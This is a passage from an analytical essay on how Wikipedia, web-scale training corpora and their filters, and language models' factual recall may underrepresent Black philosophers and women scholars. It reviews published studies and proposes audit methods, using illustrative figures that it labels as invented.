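That is evidence of a racial gap beyond career differences, but it is imprecise, and the data are ten years old. The 95% confidence interval for the racial difference runs from 1% lower odds to 47% lower. The result also isn't specific to Black sociologists, who were 6% of the sample, or about 180 people. If 7% of them had articles, that would be about a dozen people, far too few for a separate estimate.

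There is a controlled comparison of philosophers by gender, but not by race. *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition* (Schellekens et al., 2019) examined 1,896 philosophers and found that men's odds of having a Wikipedia article were about 1.6 times those of women with the same h-index. At an h-index of 10, the paper's equation gives a man a 28% chance of having an article and a woman 19%. A woman would need an h-index of about 16 to reach 28%. The equation includes only gender and h-index, so career length or specialism could account for some of the difference.

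Better controls can shrink such a gap a lot. Venus followed more than 32,000 economists from 2001 to 2019 and found that women were 53% less likely than men to have an article. After controlling for publications, citations, prizes, fellowships and editorial posts, the difference was 9%. The remaining gap also closed over time. Given the women's records, editors chose too few women in the 2000s and too many in the 2010s. The later excess came mostly from editors in gender-equality projects, while other editors had become even-handed by about 2011.

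Among biology professors, the gender gap in Wikipedia coverage has reversed. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar checked 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at 146 American research universities. Dolan (2026) reports in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* that 9.36% of the women had an article in 2024, against 7.47% of the men, making women 25% more likely to have one. Coverage was roughly equal for male and female assistant professors, but among full professors, 19.42% of women and 12.66% of men had an article. Men were more likely to have an article until 2018. The historical figures leave out anyone who had retired or moved on by 2024, so the older gap may have been somewhat different.

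A German result is probably closer to the situation in philosophy. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany in which women were more likely than comparable men to have a German Wikipedia article, but only in science and technology. The number of articles a professor had published and the awards they had won made no detectable difference. Press coverage helped slightly, and professors who networked more were also more likely to have a Wikipedia article. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if volunteers mostly write about people they have heard of.

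The old finding that Wikipedia overlooks women scholars no longer holds everywhere. The finding about non-white sociologists could also be out of date, but the progress for women is not enough to assume so. Editors in Women in Red and similar projects wrote about half of the new biographies of women in the biology sample, and a campaign that chooses people by gender may not improve coverage of Black men, or of Black women if its members mostly pick white women.

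Some researchers compare only the scholars who already have articles, which is an unreliable way to tell whether men and women face different standards for inclusion. Women biologists with articles had fewer publications and citations than men with articles, which Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar read as a sign that men now face a higher standard. They may be right about biology, since women were also more likely than men to have an article at most levels of the h-index. But women sociologists with articles also had lower h-indexes than the men (a median of 22 against 27), even though women were *less* likely than similar men to have an article. Men had higher h-indexes across the whole sample, so the men with articles would tend to have higher ones whatever the standard was.

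### Whether deletion causes the gap

For women, at least, the larger problem seems to be articles that nobody writes rather than articles that get deleted, despite stories like Phelps's. Adams and colleagues reviewed 6,323 deletion discussions about academics and found that the outcomes for women and men differed by one percentage point, which is well within chance. They couldn't control for how notable the people were. Venus also traced the gap among economists to missing articles rather than deleted ones.

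Women's biographies seem to face more challenges than men's. Huq and Ciampaglia studied almost two million biographies and the whole history of the deletion process up to November 2023. They found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's, but took longer to agree on deleting them. Martini found something similar in the German edition in 2020, where editors questioned women's biographies more often but did not delete them more often. Someone still has to spend time defending each challenged article.

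A count of deleted biographies misses those that were merged or redirected into other articles. Huq and Ciampaglia found that editors merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. Some of the text may survive a merge, but the woman no longer has her own article.

In *“Too Soon” to Count?* (2023), the main study of race and deletion on Wikipedia, Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi scored the online presence of 843 academics based on mentions in the news. Editors had nominated all 843 academics' biographies for deletion between 2017 and 2020. White men whose articles survived had significantly higher scores than white men whose articles didn't survive. There was no significant difference among white women or among men and women of colour. They concluded that editors apply the notability rules unevenly by race and gender.

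XOR'easter, who edits Wikipedia, wrote a long and rather angry review of this study. XOR'easter objects that the score doesn't measure what editors look for. Wikipedia's guidance warns against counting search results, and academics can qualify through citations or a named chair without any news coverage. A more damaging objection is that the sample had 419 white men but only 69 women of colour, and a difference of the same size is much harder to detect in the smaller group. The gap between the median scores of kept and deleted articles was actually larger for women of colour than for white men.

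Lemieux and colleagues also found that editors applied the label "too soon", meaning not notable yet, to women who were further along in their careers than the men who got it. But the researchers gave a career score of zero to everyone outside the usual academic ranks, including both graduate students and senior scientists in industry, so the averages are hard to interpret. XOR'easter is not a neutral judge of Wikipedia, but these objections don't depend on who makes them. The sample also contains only biographies that editors had already nominated, so it can't show whether they nominate Black scholars more often, which remains an open question.

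### Length, links and labels

After checking whether a philosopher has an article, an auditor should measure how long it is and how many independent sources it cites, because one article may have three sentences and another thirty pages. Different measures can give different results. In the biology sample, articles about women were longer than articles about men with the same h-index, while Bayer and Czarking0 report no gender difference in how often people read or edited them.

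How an article is linked and labelled needs a separate check. Readers reach many articles through links from other articles. *The most influential philosophers in Wikipedia* (Rollin and Lages, 2025) measures how well linked 237 philosophers and other thinkers are, using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank models a reader who clicks on a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random article the other 15%. An article's PageRank is the share of this reader's visits that it gets in the long run, so links from well-linked articles count for more.

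In the combined ranking from nine language editions, the first 38 names were all Western by the study's classification. Confucius came 39th and Avicenna (Ibn Sina) 47th. That classification is fairly broad, since it includes Augustine, who came from what is now Algeria.

Neither Du Bois nor Fanon is among the 237 philosophers Rollin and Lages ranked, but this doesn't mean that their articles have few links. Rollin and Lages took the names from a French Wikipedia page on philosophers through the ages and kept only those with an article in all nine editions in May 2017. The Greek sophist Gorgias was excluded because the Portuguese edition had no article on him. Either step could have excluded Du Bois and Fanon before their articles were ranked.

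Search results depend on how people are labelled. If Wikidata lists Angela Davis's occupation only as "activist", a query for philosophers will miss her, however good her Wikipedia article is. Labels can also include people who don't fit the category. Adams and colleagues checked the living people whom Wikipedia classed as American sociologists but who weren't in their sample. Almost a quarter, including journalists and religious leaders, did not meet the study's definition of a sociologist.

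### Other languages and specialist encyclopedias

Someone who checks only English Wikipedia will miss philosophers whom other editions cover. In the rankings by Rollin and Lages, Aristotle came first in all nine editions, but each edition tended to favour its own tradition. Half of the German top ten wrote in German, the Chinese top ten included Confucius, Zhu Xi and Mencius, and Avicenna came fifth in the Arabic edition but was in no other top ten.

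The editions are still more alike than one might expect. Excluding Arabic, two editions ordered an average of 18% of pairs of philosophers differently, compared with 36% for English Wikipedia and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rollin and Lages suggest that editors of other editions use the English one as a reference, and that automated programs copy material from it. A philosopher missing from the English edition may therefore be missing from others too.

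The nine editions were Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Africans read several of these, but none of the nine is in Swahili, Yoruba or Zulu. Wikidata gives a rough idea of how thin coverage is in such languages. Kronk found that 88.1% of the people in Wikidata have a short description in English, 44.5% in German and 1.8% in Swahili.

Unlike Wikipedia, specialist encyclopedias control who writes their entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invites scholars to write, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts submissions from scholars and sends them to reviewers. Neither gives every major philosopher a separate entry. Of the 237 people in the Wikipedia study, 150 had their own entry in the Stanford encyclopedia and 108 had one in the Internet Encyclopedia, which covered Hegel, Russell, Popper and Sartre in articles on their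 ideas instead. A missing entry for Fanon would therefore be weak evidence of neglect if the encyclopedia discussed him at length in other articles.

### Auditing a roster of Black philosophers

An auditor could check the BlackList, or a roster like it, as follows.

1. Write down each person's full name, other spellings, birth year, main employer and one major work, and note where the information on race comes from.
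2. Compile a comparison list of philosophers who are not Black by the same rules. For professors, the simplest way is to list everyone in a set of departments, as Adams and colleagues did.
3. Search Wikidata for every name and spelling, and confirm each match by birth year or major work. Don't filter by ethnic group or occupation. A confirmed record also lists the person's Wikipedia articles in every language.
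4. On one fixed date, record whether each person has an article in each chosen edition, only a redirect, or nothing. For people without an article, search the archive of deletion discussions, which anyone can read even though only administrators can see the deleted text.
5. For each article, record the number of words, the independent sources, the links from other articles, and how the first sentence describes the person.
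6. In the specialist encyclopedia, check for an entry of the person's own, then for discussion in other entries, and then for citations in the bibliographies.
7. Compare the two lists, first as they stand and then among people of similar career stage and citation record.

The most common mistake will probably be a false match, since many people share a name with a footballer or a politician. Missed matches are a bigger problem because they may affect one list more than the other. If African names have more variant spellings in English sources than European names do, a careless search will miss more of them and make the gap look larger than it is.

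The measured gap also depends on how the compilers of a roster found their names. If they used Wikipedia, nearly everyone on the roster will have an article and the gap will seem to disappear. A roster that deliberately includes early-career scholars, as the BlackList does, will look badly covered next to a comparison list of famous professors.

The audit covers too few people to detect small differences reliably. Suppose that 60% of the 158 people on the BlackList had articles, compared with 70% of the people on a comparison list of the same length (both percentages are invented). The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 20 percentage points, so even a ten-point gap might be due to chance.

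The last step on the list has the same weakness as a comparison with the canon. If other philosophers cite Black philosophers less than their work deserves, this step treats the missing citations as a lack of merit. Adams and colleagues call their estimate conservative for this reason. The raw gap includes what publishers, universities and the press contributed before Wikipedia editors got involved, and the adjusted gap is closer to what the editors added, so an audit should report both.

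## Counting who appears in web-scale training text

An encyclopedia audit covers only a small part of what a chatbot has learned from. Philosophers also appear in newspapers, course pages, blogs, book reviews and bookshop listings. Much of that text reaches developers through Common Crawl, a non-profit organization that copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. Developers then use a series of programs to filter out most of the text, and some of these programs remove more from some groups than from others.

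Text by Black philosophers is different from text about them. Charles Mills's essay on Kant has a Black author but is mostly about a white philosopher, while an encyclopedia entry on Amo may well have a white author. A model can learn to name Amo only from text that names him, so text about philosophers matters more when a model lists them, although a byline also names its author. But the older studies of filters mostly measured writing by a group or in a dialect associated with it.

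### How a web crawl becomes a corpus

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a good example because its makers published how they built it and outsiders have since examined it. It began as Common Crawl's snapshot of the web from April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.1 billion English pages before cleaning and 365 million after. The text shrank from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion. Cleaning therefore kept about a third of the pages and a ninth of the text.

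The first losses happen before any cleaning, when the crawler misses a page. Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers, but it hosted only 0.03% as many pages as the United States, or about 27 pages in the sample. This count exaggerates Nigeria's absence, since many Nigerian sites are presumably hosted abroad.

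Next, a program extracts the text from each page. Words in a scanned image are lost unless someone has converted them to text. C4's cleaning also deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark, which removed menus and buttons but also lists. If a web page had listed the 158 names on the BlackList one per line, C4 would have lost all of them.

Language identification comes next. C4 kept a page only if a program rated it at least 99% likely to be in English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that such programs can misclassify English passages full of people's names or places outside the English-speaking world. Pages in two languages also get low scores. An English article about Yoruba ideas of personhood, with long quotations in Yoruba, might therefore fail.

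Developers then apply quality filters. Some are simple rules about length, repetition or forbidden words. Others are classifiers, small models that score each page. For GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier gave a page a high score if it resembled the first group. A newer method is to have a large language model grade some pages for educational value and train a small model to imitate the grades. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a popular open corpus, did this with Meta's Llama 3.

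Developers also remove duplicates, which may narrow the gap a little. Many sites carry the same translation of Kant, so he loses more copies than a philosopher with a single page. Finally, developers decide how much weight to give each source, and can train the model on one source several times and on another only once.

### What the early audits found

C4 excluded any page containing a word from a public list that includes "sex", "porn" and various slurs. This rule would have excluded an article on sex discrimination or a philosophy paper that quotes a slur to analyse it. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list and sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

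They also classified each page by the variety of English it most resembled, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. These are the best-known figures about race in training data, but we can learn little from them about Black philosophers, who mostly publish in academic English, which the model would have classed as White-aligned.

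In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The individual effects were small. For example, where local house prices were twice as high, a school's average score was one percentage point higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics in the main analysis, which did not include race, explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

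Subject matter made a bigger difference. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction, which might matter for a thinker like Aimé Césaire, who wrote poetry and plays. The scores were unrelated to accuracy, as articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well.

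Lucy and colleagues examined who writes the pages that filters remove. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted what the owners said about their work and location, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages would retain 26% of those from sites about research and universities if the filter were a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia-like text. With a classifier like GPT-3's, the same cutoff would retain 34% of the pages by self-described historians. Removing only the bottom 10% with the GPT-3-like classifier would still remove 33% of the pages by home inspectors.

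A philosopher with a university website probably benefits from these filters. A community organizer who writes about justice on a personal blog may not, because "blog" was among the subjects that several filters removed most often. One language identifier, however, removed 8% of university sites, compared with about 5% of all pages. It was also 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues chose not to study race or gender, because people seldom state either on such pages and guessing would have introduced errors.

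### What has changed in newer corpora

These audits tested filters from 2019 to 2023, and open corpora have since grown much larger. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, has more than 15 trillion tokens of English text from web crawls between 2013 and 2025, about a hundred times as many as C4.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the dialect count on 12 open corpora. African American Language, their term for the dialect, was the most likely classification for 0.07% of the documents in C4, 0.12% in Dolma, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.01% in DCLM. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with high educational scores, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. They also ran 16 newer filters on web pages, and 13 gave lower average scores to the African American pages than to the White-aligned ones.

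Their own checks cast some doubt on these numbers. Three native speakers of African American Language read samples from C4 and found recognizable features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages that the classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be written in it. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used pages rated 80% or higher, so some of the low scores may have been fair judgments of spam. The dialect's true share could be even lower than the published figure, unless the classifier also missed a lot of it.

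A filter for educational value could easily remove most of the dialect and still keep every page about Du Bois, so finding out what happens to text about people requires counting names. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted names in five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. A program picked out personal names, matched them to Wikipedia titles and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database derived mainly from Wikidata. The samples contained an average of 128,025 mentions each. Western men accounted for 67% of them, Western women for 17%, men from formerly colonized countries or minorities for 12%, and women from those groups for 4%.

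They then applied seven filters and concluded that filters meant to reduce harm make vulnerable groups less visible. C4's word list fits that conclusion for women, but its effect is tiny. It removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. If mentions disappeared at the same rates, women's share would have fallen from 21.5% to about 21.2%. The quality filters removed far more text and had the opposite effect. The harsher of the two removed 44.6% of the sentences about Western men and about 33% of those about women, which would have raised women's share to nearly 25%. The share of people from formerly colonized groups stayed near 16% with every filter.

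The imbalance among named people therefore seems to come mostly from the web, before any filtering. The 16% figure doesn't apply to Black people specifically, because the category covers most of the world outside the West and includes African Americans only if Wikidata records their ethnicity, which it rarely does. The method also excludes anyone without a Wikipedia page.

A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, reports more alarming figures, but only for sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. Among those sentences, C4's word list matched 61.4% of the ones that mentioned women and 47.3% of the ones that mentioned men. This doesn't mean that the list would remove most text about women. The list also matched 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, which is so extreme that I suspect a few spam pages were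 repeated many times.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers didn't measure race. They had chosen many of the 500 sentences because the automated systems disagreed about them, so the 88.5% figure may not hold for flagged text in general.

The newest corpora also share a filter. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open Swiss model, explains that the educational subsets of FineWeb and DCLM were selected with the same classifier. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers used that classifier on web pages and on textbooks written by a language model. If the classifier undervalues some kinds of pages about African philosophy, the mistake will affect every model trained on data it filtered. Model-written textbooks could add to the problem, because a model that seldom mentions Amo will presumably leave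 him out of most textbooks it writes.

### The estimate that women wrote 26.5% of GPT-3's training text

In *Who Authors the Internet?*, Kuntz and Silva (2023) tried to work out who wrote GPT-3's training data without having access to it. The two University of Pittsburgh researchers found a proxy for women's share of authorship in each of the five sources OpenAI had listed, then averaged the results using OpenAI's weights.

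| Source | Weight in training | Stand-in for women's authorship | Women's share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | Average for patent owners, Wikipedia editors and journalists | 19% | 11.4 points |
| Web pages popular on Reddit | 22% | Reddit users | 31% | 6.8 points |
| Two collections of books | 16% | Authors of recent books | 50% | 8.0 points |
| Wikipedia | 3% | Wikipedia editors worldwide | 9% | 0.3 points |

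The contributions add up to 26.5%. The weights add up to 101% because of rounding.

The first row affects the total most and has the weakest basis. Kuntz and Silva chose patents, Wikipedia and news because these were prominent among the 25 largest sites in C4, but all 25 together supply only about 1% of its text. They weighted the three equally, although C4 has about five times as much text from Google's patent site as from Wikipedia. Also, a patent's owner often isn't the person who drafted it. Each ten-point change in the Common Crawl figure changes the total by six points, so the total would be about 21% if women wrote 10% of that text and about 39% if they wrote 40%.

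The Reddit figure describes the people who shared links, who usually didn't write the linked pages. The figure for books assumes that OpenAI's collections, whose contents it never disclosed, resemble recent publishing. Women wrote 18% of the books published in 1960, and using that share would lower the total to about 21%. The Wikipedia figure is old, but it hardly affects the total because its weight is 3%.

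Kuntz and Silva admit most of this and say that their main finding is the number of assumptions involved. Women probably wrote less than half of GPT-3's training text, since the Common Crawl figure would have to be about 58% to bring the total to 50% with the other rows unchanged. But the 26.5% estimate is too uncertain to justify a decimal place. It also concerns a model from 2020, and it measures how much of the text women wrote, not how often the text mentions women. Kuntz and Silva made no estimate by race.

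### Wikipedia's weight and the languages of the web

Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training mix, far more than it would have without a deliberate choice. In C4, where it was given no extra weight, Wikipedia supplied about 200 million of 156 billion tokens, or 0.13%. OpenAI used the sources it considered better two or three times during GPT-3's training. More recent recipes also add Wikipedia separately. *IMU-1*, for example, includes a Wikipedia dataset as a source of reliable knowledge.

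Wikipedia also affects which other pages are kept in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3's classifier partly on Wikipedia as an example of good text, and Meta used a classifier for its first LLaMA model that favoured pages like those Wikipedia cites. Any imbalance in whom Wikipedia covers could therefore spread to the rest of the corpus, although the name counts above suggest that such filters don't worsen the imbalance, at least for women.

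*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English made up 42.08% of the content in Common Crawl's November 2025 release, and Russian, the second most common language, made up 6.48%. FineWeb-2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but the world has about 7,600 living languages.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has online. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, point out that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has very little, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a great deal. They classify 27% of languages as "invisible giants", strong in daily life but nearly absent online, and describe them as having millions of speakers. Their method doesn't support that speaker count, because the group includes every language above the median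 for strength and below the median for online presence, and the median language has few speakers.

A count of Black philosophers in an English corpus misses part of the record, because Fanon and Césaire wrote in French, and Nyerere wrote in Swahili as well as English. Filters can widen the gap between languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common filter that compares pages in each language with that language's Wikipedia, so the filter has little training text when that Wikipedia is small. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a new classifier for educational content because FineWeb's had been trained only on English.

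### Counting one philosopher in an open corpus

To measure how much text about Charles Mills an open corpus contains, an auditor first chooses the corpus and version, then lists the forms of his name: Charles Mills, Charles W. Mills, Charles Wade Mills, and "Mills, Charles" for bibliographies. For Amo, the auditor must include the Latin form, Antonius Guilielmus Amo, but can't include "Amo" alone because it is also Latin for "I love".

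Searching trillions of words requires an index, a file that records where each phrase occurs. Dodge and colleagues put one online for C4, and Infini-gram, a free search engine, counts exact phrases in several newer corpora. Researchers can also search by website. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles that researchers extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by matching web addresses. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a corpus includes pages from African universities and philosophy encyclopedias.

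A search for the philosopher Charles W. Mills can also return documents about the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who was also called Charles W. Mills. There are too many matches to read, so the auditor draws 200 matching documents at random and checks who each one is about. If 120 are about the philosopher, about 60% of all the matches probably are, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The auditor also records how many of the documents about the philosopher have "philosopher" or "philosophy" within, say, 50 words of his name. A page that calls Mills a philosopher seems more useful for learning to answer "Name 10 philosophers" than one that only lists him among the speakers at an event.

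Here is how the result might look next to John Rawls, whose theory of justice Mills criticized. All the numbers are invented.

| | Mills | Rawls | Rawls documents for each Mills document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that match the name | 3,000 | 40,000 | 13 |
| After removing namesakes | 1,800 | 38,000 | 21 |
| With "philosopher" or "philosophy" nearby | 990 | 26,600 | 27 |

In this illustration, the raw search understates the gap by about half, because many of the documents counted for Mills are about somebody else. With other names, it could overstate the gap.

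The auditor should count documents as well as mentions, because a single online book about Mills might use his name 400 times and make coverage look wide. Document counts can also mislead, because a "related articles" link can put a name on 500 pages of one site. Counting the separate websites that mention Mills guards against both problems.

The auditor repeats this for every name on the roster and on a comparison list made by the same rules. The total for the BlackList would depend heavily on a few very famous people, such as Angela Davis and Malcolm X, so the median count per philosopher is worth reporting too.

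To find people named alongside the word "philosopher" whom a search for known names would miss, the auditor takes every sentence that contains the word, runs a program that detects personal names, and ranks the people by how many documents they appear in. The ranking shows which names appear most often as examples of philosophers in a model's training text, and how far down the first Black philosopher comes. The auditor should check by hand whether the program detects African names as reliably as European ones. It is also better to keep people without a Wikipedia page, whom Stranisci and Hardmeier's method drops.

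### What outsiders can learn about closed corpora

These methods don't work for the corpora behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because outsiders can't search them. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that newer ones tend to describe filtering vaguely or not at all. For example, they found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the reports on Claude and Grok-2. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to give further details of how it built its dataset, citing competition and safety.

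Auditors therefore use open corpora as a proxy. This is reasonable for public web data, since closed developers can draw on the same Common Crawl pages. If Rawls appears on 20 times as many pages as Mills in FineWeb, Dolma and DCLM alike, the ratio is unlikely to be vastly different in the web pages that a closed developer collected. The three corpora don't provide independent evidence, though, because they all rely heavily on Common Crawl.

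The proxy is much weaker for everything else. A developer may have licensed academic journals, scanned books or generated synthetic text, and any of these could change the ratio a lot. Mills's work is mainly in books and journals, so a web corpus might badly undercount him. Outsiders also don't know how many times the developer repeated each source.

Wikipedia page views and search result counts are easier to get than a corpus count, but they reflect public interest and the search engine's methods as much as the amount of text. An auditor can also test whether a model completes a passage from a particular page, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia. A correct completion suggests that the model learned the passage or something close to it. A failure proves little, because models don't retain most of what they train on, and a page about Amo could have been in the corpus without leaving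 a detectable trace.

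## How scarce text turns into a missing name

Researchers have found that models are much more likely to learn facts that appear in many documents. Even when a model has learned about a philosopher, it may list better-documented philosophers instead.

### Fewer documents, worse recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents supported the answer to each question in two large sets of factual questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got about 25% of questions right when there were about ten supporting documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

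People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model on C4, deleted every document that supported a sample of the questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, but only slightly worse on questions that had few to lose, because the first model had mostly failed those too. This is good evidence that having fewer relevant documents causes models to do worse.

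When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject didn't predict whether a model would answer correctly. A thousand pages that list Mills among the speakers at a conference may therefore teach a model very little about what he argued. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked by hand contained any relevant information. But they agreed closely across five open corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others. This supports using open corpora as a proxy for closed ones.

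In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They turned facts from Wikidata into 14,000 questions and tested ten models. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. The gains from larger models came mostly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rarely mentioned subjects.

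That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled most of the obscure facts it had stored, though it still did better on popular subjects. The improvement over GPT-3 is large, although the comparison is loose because the questions were different.

Older models were especially bad at answering questions about scholars. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that models got only about 10% of questions about academics right, and that GPT-4 got 16% right even for the best-known academics.

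The February 2026 survey by Badhe and colleagues collects several explanations, besides the weaker training signal, for why rare facts are hard to retrieve. A common English word is usually a single token, but an unfamiliar surname may be split into several fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Models also store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the interference affects rare ones most. A model can also reduce its average training error by predicting something typical, such as, in the survey's example, that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. A similar prediction could hide the fact that Amo was a philosopher. The survey doesn't estimate how much each effect matters for people's names.

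### Which scholars models recognize

The best recent evidence on people comes from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026). Li and Shi asked 36 models, without web search, about each of 4,685 people, products and other subjects. They gave each model the name and, for a scholar, the job, employer and field, and told it to answer "unknown" if it didn't recognize the name. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers and counted one as recognition only if it included a correct, specific fact that couldn't be guessed from the question. A subject's score, called NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that recognized it. Invented people scored 0.02 at most.

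Winners of the Nobel Prize, the Fields Medal and the Turing Award (computing's top prize) scored above 0.95 on average. Ordinary working researchers scored 0.40, and gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad only 0.12. Li and Shi conclude that recognition goes to people whose names are attached to distinctively named work. Researchers who had introduced a named machine-learning method scored 0.65, though the method was usually better known than the person. For example, the training method DPO scored 0.92, and Rafael Rafailov, who introduced it, scored 0.61. By analogy, a model might give a user more information about *The Racial Contract* than about Mills, who wrote it.

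Among 603 researchers, the h-index, which is based on citations, explained only about 22% of the variation in recognition. Computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than colleagues at San Diego and Irvine with similar citation counts. Li and Shi attribute this to the amount of English text around an institution, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials. Their explanation is a plausible inference, but the comparison doesn't include a count of the text about each professor. American computer science faculty had an average recognition score of 0.64, Chinese faculty 0.33 and Indian faculty 0.26. Men's names scored 0.085 higher than women's.

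Li and Shi also tested 258 news events. Recognition depended much more on how high public interest peaked than on how long it lasted, presumably because people write most of the text at the peak. A burst of obituaries might therefore make a chatbot more likely to recognize a philosopher's name than years of steady readership would.

Some academics hope to influence models through what they write. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks writing for AIs is probably a thinker's best chance of intellectual immortality, and the philosopher Craig Warmke, who wants models to train on his work. In a comment on the post, Andrew Richmond replies that an author's own text is a tiny part of what a model learns from. He thinks that Cowen influences models because a huge number of people cite and debate him, and that a lesser-known economist couldn't match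 that influence by adding papers to the training data.

The evidence mostly supports Richmond. Accuracy rises with the number of documents, and other people write most of the documents about any well-known thinker. The low figure for citations doesn't weaken his case, because an h-index leaves out discussion in reviews, lectures and blog posts. If he is right, Black philosophers can't close the gap by publishing more while other philosophers ignore their work. Their own writing could still help a model describe their ideas accurately when a user asks about them by name.

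Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, tested a harder kind of recall. They chose 1,596 scholars from ten fields and eight world regions, half from the most cited quarter and half from the least cited. They asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to list each scholar's main coauthors without web search. The score was the share of the real coauthors' surnames that a model produced.

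| Model | Database used as the check | Highly cited scholars | Less cited scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | OpenAlex | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Google Scholar | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | OpenAlex | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Google Scholar | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | OpenAlex | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Google Scholar | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Scores were higher for highly cited scholars in every comparison, but the OpenAlex scores are probably too high. OpenAlex listed an average of 172 coauthors per scholar, compared with 15 in Google Scholar, so a wrong name had many more chances to match. The matching rule was also so loose that it accepted "Zhang" for "Chang". With a strict rule, DeepSeek's OpenAlex scores fell to 0.33 for highly cited scholars and 0.10 for less cited ones, which makes the relative gap larger.

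The expected disadvantage for less cited scholars was weak in a few areas. When Kalhor and Mashhadi checked DeepSeek's answers against Google Scholar, they found no significant difference between highly and less cited scholars in clinical medicine or in Sub-Saharan Africa. For Mixtral, they found no significant difference in North Africa or in several fields, including clinical medicine. They suggest that the training data may cover less cited scholars in these areas comparatively well.

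The evidence for these exceptions is weak. Both models showed significant gaps in every field and region when checked against OpenAlex, and Llama showed a significant gap in Sub-Saharan Africa with either database. Each region had only about 100 scholars in each group, so the tests could easily miss a moderate difference. A narrow gap within Africa also doesn't mean that models treat African scholars equally, because the gap can be narrow when a model performs badly even on highly cited African scholars.

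### How a list enlarges a skew

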